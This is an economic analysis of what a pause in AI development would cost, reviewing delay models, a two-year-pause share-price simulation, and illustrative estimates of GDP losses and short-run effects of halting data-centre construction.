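*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) includes a reason to delay, which these models lack. In its model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether it is harmful, but each year without a disaster is evidence that it is harmless.

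Let O and N be an industry's yearly output with the old and the new technology, growing at g0 and g1, and let r be the discount rate. Let h be the chance each year that a disaster strikes and the industry is stuck, and let the damage each year be d times N. If the new technology suits all industries equally well, the industry should switch when

N − O > h × [O / (r − g0) + (d − 1) × N / (r − g1)]

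The left side is the gain from using the new technology this year. The right side is the expected loss, which is the output the old technology would have kept producing plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output.

Suppose O is 1, N is 1.2, r is 5 percent, g0 is 2 percent, g1 is 3 percent and d is 2. The technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If it is, disaster has a 5 percent chance of striking each year, and half of industries get stuck, so h is 0.25 percent. The gain is 0.20 and the expected loss is 0.23, so the industry should wait. After about a year and a half without a disaster, the danger looks small enough to switch. Industries where less can go wrong should switch sooner, so the best path for the whole economy is gradual adoption that speeds up as confidence grows.

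Waiting becomes more attractive if the new technology grows by 4 percent a year instead of 3. The expected loss rises to 0.38, and the industry should wait about five years. Damage grows along with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a mistake more harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, which a short wait barely affects. As g1 approaches r, the best level of adoption falls almost to zero.

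This result supports delaying the use of AI more strongly than it supports halting training, because in the model the new technology keeps improving at g1 whether or not anyone uses it. An industry that waits a year loses only that year's gain of 0.2, which is a level effect, and then adopts the same technology it would have had anyway.

A halt in training stops N from growing. If N stands still for a year and then grows at 3 percent again, it is about 3 percent lower in every later year. For an industry that already uses the new technology safely, that loss comes to 0.03 × 1.2 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 1.8, nine times the loss from waiting a year to adopt it. This loss comes from slower growth and gets larger as g1 rises. Slower growth in N would also reduce the damage from a disaster, so a halt could still be worthwhile. But the claim that short delays matter little when growth is fast holds only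 if N keeps growing during the delay.

### Speed limits

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. In *Technology Speed Limits*, by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), people also learn by using the technology on a larger scale. Waiting to learn postpones the benefits, while learning by scaling up risks spreading a harmful technology that nobody can withdraw.

A regulator in this model chooses how far the technology may spread in each period so as to maximise

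the expected sum of β^(t−1) × V(belief, scale)

Here V is society's benefit in period t, given what the regulator then believes about the danger, and β is the weight on next period's benefits relative to this period's. The scale cannot fall from one period to the next.

Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year if it is safe and −30 a year if it is harmful, and there is an 80 percent chance that it is safe. With a discount factor of β = 0.95, scaling it up now is worth 40 on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe, waiting is worth 152, because the regulator can then stop a harmful technology before it spreads. If waiting would reveal nothing, it is worth 38. In both cases the loss from delay is a level effect, since society gives up one year of benefits and can then scale up fully. The model leaves out the possibility that waiting also slows later improvement.

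Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should set the path it would choose itself as an upper limit, and raise that limit as evidence comes in. Companies may go slower. No other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, even if companies know more than the regulator or care less about the harm. Among policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A pause of fixed length isn't a limit of this kind unless the regulator expects to learn nothing before it ends.

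How much people learn during a pause depends on what it stops. If existing models stay in use, people can learn from experience with them as well as from the passage of time. But they won't learn about dangers that appear only in more capable models, and a long pause could give up a lot of growth while revealing little about those dangers.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper from 2024, Jones considers a risk that no later policy could undo. AI raises income by a fraction g in each year that people use it, but each year of use also carries a small chance x of human extinction. In a simple version with no other source of growth, people should go on using AI as long as

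g > x × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them. At some point they should stop.

If g is 10 percent, x is 1 percent and v starts at 6, people should stop when v reaches 10. If a 10 percent rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor (a relative risk aversion of 1), that takes 40 years, and humanity has a 67 percent chance of surviving them. If extra income loses its value faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), people should stop after about four and a half years, with a 96 percent chance of survival. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so the model can justify accepting the risk for decades or for only a few years. Acemoglu and Lensman add that the answer also depends on whether the benefit from consumption has an upper limit.

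In this model, a delay has a growth effect while people are using AI. But the economies with and without the delay both stop at the same income, where the risk is no longer worth taking, so the only lasting effect of the delay is that the economy reaches that income later.

Jones has also estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the danger. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. We can use the same figure to calculate how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. If AI will eventually raise output by 20 percent, the delay costs about $18,000 per American before discounting, so it would have to reduce the chance of a fatal catastrophe by at least 0.18 percentage points. If advanced AI would instead raise growth from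 2 to 4 percent a year, the delay costs about $45,000 per person over 25 years, and the reduction would have to be at least 0.45 points.

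## Estimates of what an AI pause would cost

Hardly anyone has published an estimate of what an AI pause would cost. Guthmann was still looking for a good one in September 2026. The closest was a May 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, in which the investor Peter McCluskey estimated how a two-year pause would affect share prices and AI companies' revenue. There seems to be no published estimate of the effect on GDP.

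Some related work answers slightly different questions. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme scenarios. In one, AI is only a set of tools that help people work. In the other, AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. The difference between the two is the cost of never having such agents, which is larger than the cost of getting them late. Clancy models a delay, but it is a one-year pause in all science rather than in AI alone. Several forecasters have estimated how a fall in AI investment would affect American growth, which is a separate and much shorter-lived cost.

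### McCluskey's two-year pause

McCluskey modelled a pause to see how it would affect personal investments and how much political opposition it would meet. In the model, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028 until 2030, an international agency restricts large data centres, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, though customers use some of the freed computing power because it is cheaper. After the pause, regulation holds progress to half its normal speed.

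| Fall in share value | At once | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that develop frontier models | 69 percent | 64 percent |
| Chipmakers | 56 percent | 50 percent |
| Companies selling AI applications | 44 percent | 34 percent |
| Hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) | 34 percent | 24 percent |
| Other companies in the S&P 500 | 12 percent | 1 percent |
| Whole S&P 500 | 27.8 percent | 17.6 percent |

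The whole index loses $20 trillion at first and is still down $12.7 trillion after a year. Companies outside AI recover almost completely, which fits McCluskey's assumption that frightened investors would briefly sell too much. The program's summary also gives an implied loss of $840 trillion in the AI sector's market value, which can't be right because the whole index is worth only $72 trillion in the model.

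The revenue figures look even worse, with AI revenue in 2040 reaching $201 trillion without a pause and $26 trillion with one. If the pause had simply moved everything back by two years, revenue in 2040 would equal the no-pause figure for 2038, which is $101 trillion. The two-year delay therefore halves revenue, and something else cuts it by a further factor of nearly four.

The rest comes from slower growth after the pause. From 2030 onwards, AI revenue grows at 65 percent of the rate it would have had that year without a pause. Revenue is about 1.8 years behind schedule when the pause ends in 2030 and 5.5 years behind by 2040, so regulation in the 2030s delays revenue about twice as much as the pause does.

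McCluskey's own sensitivity tests show the same thing for share prices. A one-year pause lowers the S&P 500 by 27.5 percent and a four-year pause by 29.6 percent, so making the pause four times as long adds only about two percentage points. Most of the fall must come from the regulation investors expect afterwards and from the initial panic, and very little from lost time. Other assumptions matter more:

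- If training dependence is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the index falls by 22.2 percent. At 0.8 it falls by 31.2 percent.
- If AI is one growth technology among several, the fall is 22.5 percent. If AI dominates growth, it is 31.8 percent.
- With both assumptions at their low values the fall is 18.9 percent, and with both at their high values it is 35.9 percent.

All these results assume that, without a pause, GDP growth would climb to 30 percent a year by 2040, which is very optimistic. McCluskey means this as a guess at what markets would expect in 2028, not as a personal forecast. The $201 trillion in AI revenue is more than six times today's American GDP. If investors in 2028 expect much less from AI, a pause would cost them much less.

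Share prices on 14 September 2026 give a small hint of how financial markets might react to a pause. After industry leaders backed calls to slow AI development, Nvidia's shares closed 3.3 percent lower and AMD's 4 percent lower, while a fund tracking the Nasdaq index lost 0.5 percent (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026). But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg explains that investors were starting to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from companies that could profit by cutting it (*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026).

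That pattern doesn't fit McCluskey's model well. In the model, a pause would cost chipmakers 56 percent of their value, so Nvidia's fall is about what we would expect if the news had made a pause 6 percentage points more likely. The hyperscalers should then have fallen by about 2 percent, but three of the five rose. One day's trading after a call for a milder slowdown is weak evidence, but it suggests that a pause might hurt hyperscalers less than McCluskey thinks.

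### Why share prices and AI revenue are not GDP

A company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, discounted to today. A $20 trillion loss in share value is about two-thirds of a year's American GDP, but it would not immediately reduce how much factories and offices could produce. Share prices also depend on interest rates, because lower rates make distant profits worth more today. McCluskey expects rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with a pause and 11 percent without one. This difference cushions the fall in share prices without adding to output.

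Lost revenue is also a misleading measure, because it can be larger or smaller than lost GDP. Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year for AI that lets it produce $3 million more. If a pause leaves chips idle and halves the price, the AI company loses $500,000 in revenue, but the firm keeps that money and still produces the extra $3 million. McCluskey's pause would have some of this effect, since it makes computing power cheaper. But if the firm had to wait two years for the AI, the economy would lose $3 million of output a year, while the AI company would lose only $1 million of revenue a year.

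Adding up companies' revenue also counts some output twice. If an AI company sells $10 billion of services and pays $6 billion of that to a cloud company, their combined revenue is $16 billion, but customers have received only $10 billion of services. GDP avoids this by counting only the value each company adds. And if customers spend less on AI, they will spend some of the money they save on other things, which also count towards GDP.

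### Waits of 90 days, one year and two years

We can use the delay formulas to estimate the effect on GDP if we choose a size and a date for AI's effect. The results below are illustrations, not forecasts. In the first row, AI raises output by 10 percent after a lag of 20 years, and the discount rate is 2 percentage points above baseline growth. A one-year delay then costs 10 × 0.99 × e^(−0.4), or 6.6 percent of one year's output.

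The other rows use the growth rates that Korinek and colleagues give for 2030 and an assumed rate of 2 percent without AI. At 5.4 percent growth, for example, a one-year delay leaves a permanent gap of 1 − e^(−0.034), or 3.3 percent.

| | 90 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level effect of 10 percent: one-time loss, as a share of one year's output | 1.7 percent | 6.6 percent | 13 percent |
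| Growth of 2.4 percent: permanent gap | 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Growth of 5.4 percent: permanent gap | 0.8 percent | 3.3 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Growth of 15.4 percent: permanent gap | 3.3 percent | 12.5 percent | 23.5 percent |

At today's American GDP, the losses in the first row equal about $0.5 trillion, $2 trillion and $4 trillion. The permanent gaps cost more over time. With growth of 5.4 percent, the yearly losses from a one-year delay add up to more than 80 percent of a year's output over 25 years, before discounting, compared with 10 percent for the level effect in the first row.

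A one-year delay makes the economy reach each level of output about seven and a half months later if AI raises growth to 5.4 percent, and about ten and a half months later if AI raises it to 15.4 percent.

These growth rows assume that growth stays at its 2030 rate forever, which goes well beyond what Korinek and colleagues claim. Their projections stop at 2030 largely because they don't allow for rapid progress in robotics. Even 5.4 percent exceeds the 4.7 percent growth in American GDP in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. At 15.4 percent, incomes would double about every five years. If AI eventually had no more work to take over, the gap would close.

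Moll and Imas take growth of 4 to 5 percent as their baseline, at which a one-year delay would leave a gap of 2 to 3 percent. They quote Amodei as saying that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent, which would raise the gap to about 8 to 12 percent. Amodei is asking for a slower pace even though his view of AI implies that delay would be very expensive.

The waiting period Amodei proposes would cost less than that, since Lifland expects it to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If AI's whole contribution to growth came that much later, the permanent gap would be 0.6 to 1.2 percent with Moll and Imas's growth rates and 2.3 to 5.3 percent with Amodei's. If a 90-day wait lasted about seven times as long as planned, as the television freeze did, it would take 21 months and cost nearly as much as the two-year wait in the table.

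### Adjusting for existing models and past technologies

The figures so far assume that a pause delays everything AI does. If only half of AI's gain needs new models, the cost of a one-year pause falls by about half, to 3.3 percent of a year's output for the level effect and a permanent gap of 1.7 percent for growth of 5.4 percent. The substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues also implies that roughly half of the gain depends on training new models. With McCluskey's other values for this share, 0.25 and 0.8, the permanent gap is 0.8 percent and 2.7 percent, respectively.

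Six months of catch-up would also halve the cost. With both adjustments, a one-year pause does about as much damage as a pure delay of 90 days. This case is fairly hopeful but not extreme. However, there is less evidence for the catch-up than for the training dependence.

The 10 percent level effect and the 20-year lag are also assumptions. We can replace them with the size of each past technology's gain and the time it took for half of that gain to arrive. The table shows the loss from a one-year delay as a share of one year's output.

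| Eventual gain in output | Lag of 20 years | Lag of 37 years, as for computers | Lag of 100 years, as for steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent, as for electricity | 5 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent |
| 29 percent, as for steam | 19 percent | 14 percent | 4 percent |
| 42 percent, as for computers | 28 percent | 20 percent | 6 percent |

If AI turns out like computers, the loss is about three times the 6.6 percent in the first illustration because the gain is so much larger, even though computers took longer than 20 years to deliver half of their gain. The social savings method gives a lower gain for computers, 18 percent, which would make the loss about 9 percent of a year's output.

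In a forecast published by ProMarket, AI adds about $1.5 trillion to American output within five years and $2 trillion, or about 6.5 percent of today's GDP, in the longer term. With a lag of five years, a one-year delay would cost just under 6 percent of a year's output, or about $1.8 trillion. This is close to the cost in the first illustration because the gain is smaller but comes sooner.

### Which assumptions matter most

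Each row of the next table changes only one assumption about a one-year pause. The starting point is either the 10 percent level effect with a 20-year lag or growth of 5.4 percent with AI, depending on which the assumption applies to.

| Assumption | Range | Cost of a one-year pause | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate with AI | 2.4 to 15.4 percent | Permanent gap of 0.4 to 12.5 percent | 31 |
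| Speed of progress after the pause | Full speed, or half speed for ten years | Gap after ten years of 3.3 to 18 percent | 6 |
| Size of the level effect | 8 to 42 percent | 5.3 to 28 percent of a year's output | 5 |
| Training dependence | 0.25 to 0.8 | Permanent gap of 0.8 to 2.7 percent | 3 |
| Discount rate minus baseline growth | 4 to 0.2 percent | 4.4 to 9.6 percent of a year's output | 2.2 |
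| Productivity lag | 42 to 5 years | 4.3 to 9 percent of a year's output | 2.1 |
| Catch-up | Six months or none | Permanent gap of 1.7 to 3.3 percent | 2 |

The estimated cost of a pause depends most on the size of AI's effect on growth. Someone who expects growth of 2.4 percent and someone who expects 15.4 percent will disagree about the cost by a factor of about 30, even if they agree on every other row. The estimate also depends on whether AI affects the level of output or its growth rate, which changes the loss over 25 years about eightfold in the illustrations above.

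The productivity lag ranks near the bottom of the assumptions that affect the estimated loss, although much of the argument from history is about how long factories took to reorganise. It would rank higher if AI could take as long as steam to raise productivity, because a lag of 100 years instead of 5 cuts the loss to about a seventh. But AI already looks faster than steam, and varying the lag between 5 and 42 years affects the loss no more than varying the discount rate does.

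The ranking depends on the ranges, and some of them are little better than guesses. Nobody knows, for example, how likely a government is to hold AI to half speed for ten years after a pause. This slowdown ranks second because its damage keeps growing. With growth of 5.4 percent, two years at half speed do about as much harm as the one-year pause. A government that wanted to limit the cost of a pause would gain more by settling how it ends than by shortening it by a month or two.

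### The short-run loss if construction stops

A pause might immediately stop some of companies' enormous spending on data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that American projects would need about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the canal, railway or electrification booms ever took.

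Subtracting this spending from GDP growth does not show what growth would be without AI, because the builders, electricity and money now going into data centres would be used elsewhere. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that American GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of that year without data centres and information processing technology (Fortune, 2025). A reader of the writer Matthew Yglesias asked whether slowing AI would burst the bubble and sink the economy. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that such subtraction changes one thing while holding the rest of the economy fixed.

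Furman has since made a much better estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), which simulates the boom with the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of this extra spending went to imports, mostly computers, which don't add to American GDP, so the boom added about 0.3 percent of GDP through investment. The rise in AI share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

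If the construction boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth in the same model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, which is far from a recession. GDP would be 0.5 percent lower in the first year and 0.75 percent lower in the second, a combined loss of about 1.25 percent of one year's output, or $380 billion. Furman warns that this is only one model. It also leaves out whatever AI adds to productivity, so the loss comes on top of the long-run costs.

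The simulation shows how the economy could use the resources elsewhere. The United States already had what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, and inflation was above target, so the extra demand from AI pushed up interest rates and held back housing. If AI investment fell, the central bank could cut rates and builders could build more houses. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and spending on new factories fell by 22 percent in a year, after adjusting for construction costs. These figures don't prove that AI crowded out other investment, since companies may have had other reasons not to build factories, but other projects have plenty of room to recover.

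The consultancy Capital Economics reaches a similar conclusion. In November 2026 it estimated that a retreat from AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. Taiwan and Korea would suffer more because they make much of the equipment. The firm thinks a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services holds up, since data centres take a long time to build and developers would have reason to finish them. A pause in training would leave that demand in place because customers could still use existing models, an advantage that a ban on new data centres would not have.

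Capital Economics also expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028, even if there is no pause. If the forecast is right, a pause like McCluskey's would begin when construction was already shrinking, and politicians might blame the pause for job losses that would have happened anyway.

In October 2025, Oxford Economics gave a gloomier forecast for a scenario in which technology investment slows and share prices fall together. American growth would fall to 0.8 percent in 2026, and world growth would fall from 2.5 to 2 percent (Fortune 2025). Its economist Adam Slater called the American figure "flirting with recession". The forecast differs from Furman's partly because of differences in how far share prices fall and how much people then cut their spending.

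Debt could also make the fall worse than in Furman's model. The five hyperscalers invested about $97 billion in 2020 and should invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than the cash their businesses bring in. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how they increasingly share the cost with outside lenders and investors through leases, joint ventures and private credit. Some of these arrangements hide how much a company may owe if a project fails. If a pause left data centres without tenants, the losses could reach banks and insurers that never saw themselves as investing in AI training, and these institutions might then lend less to other borrowers.
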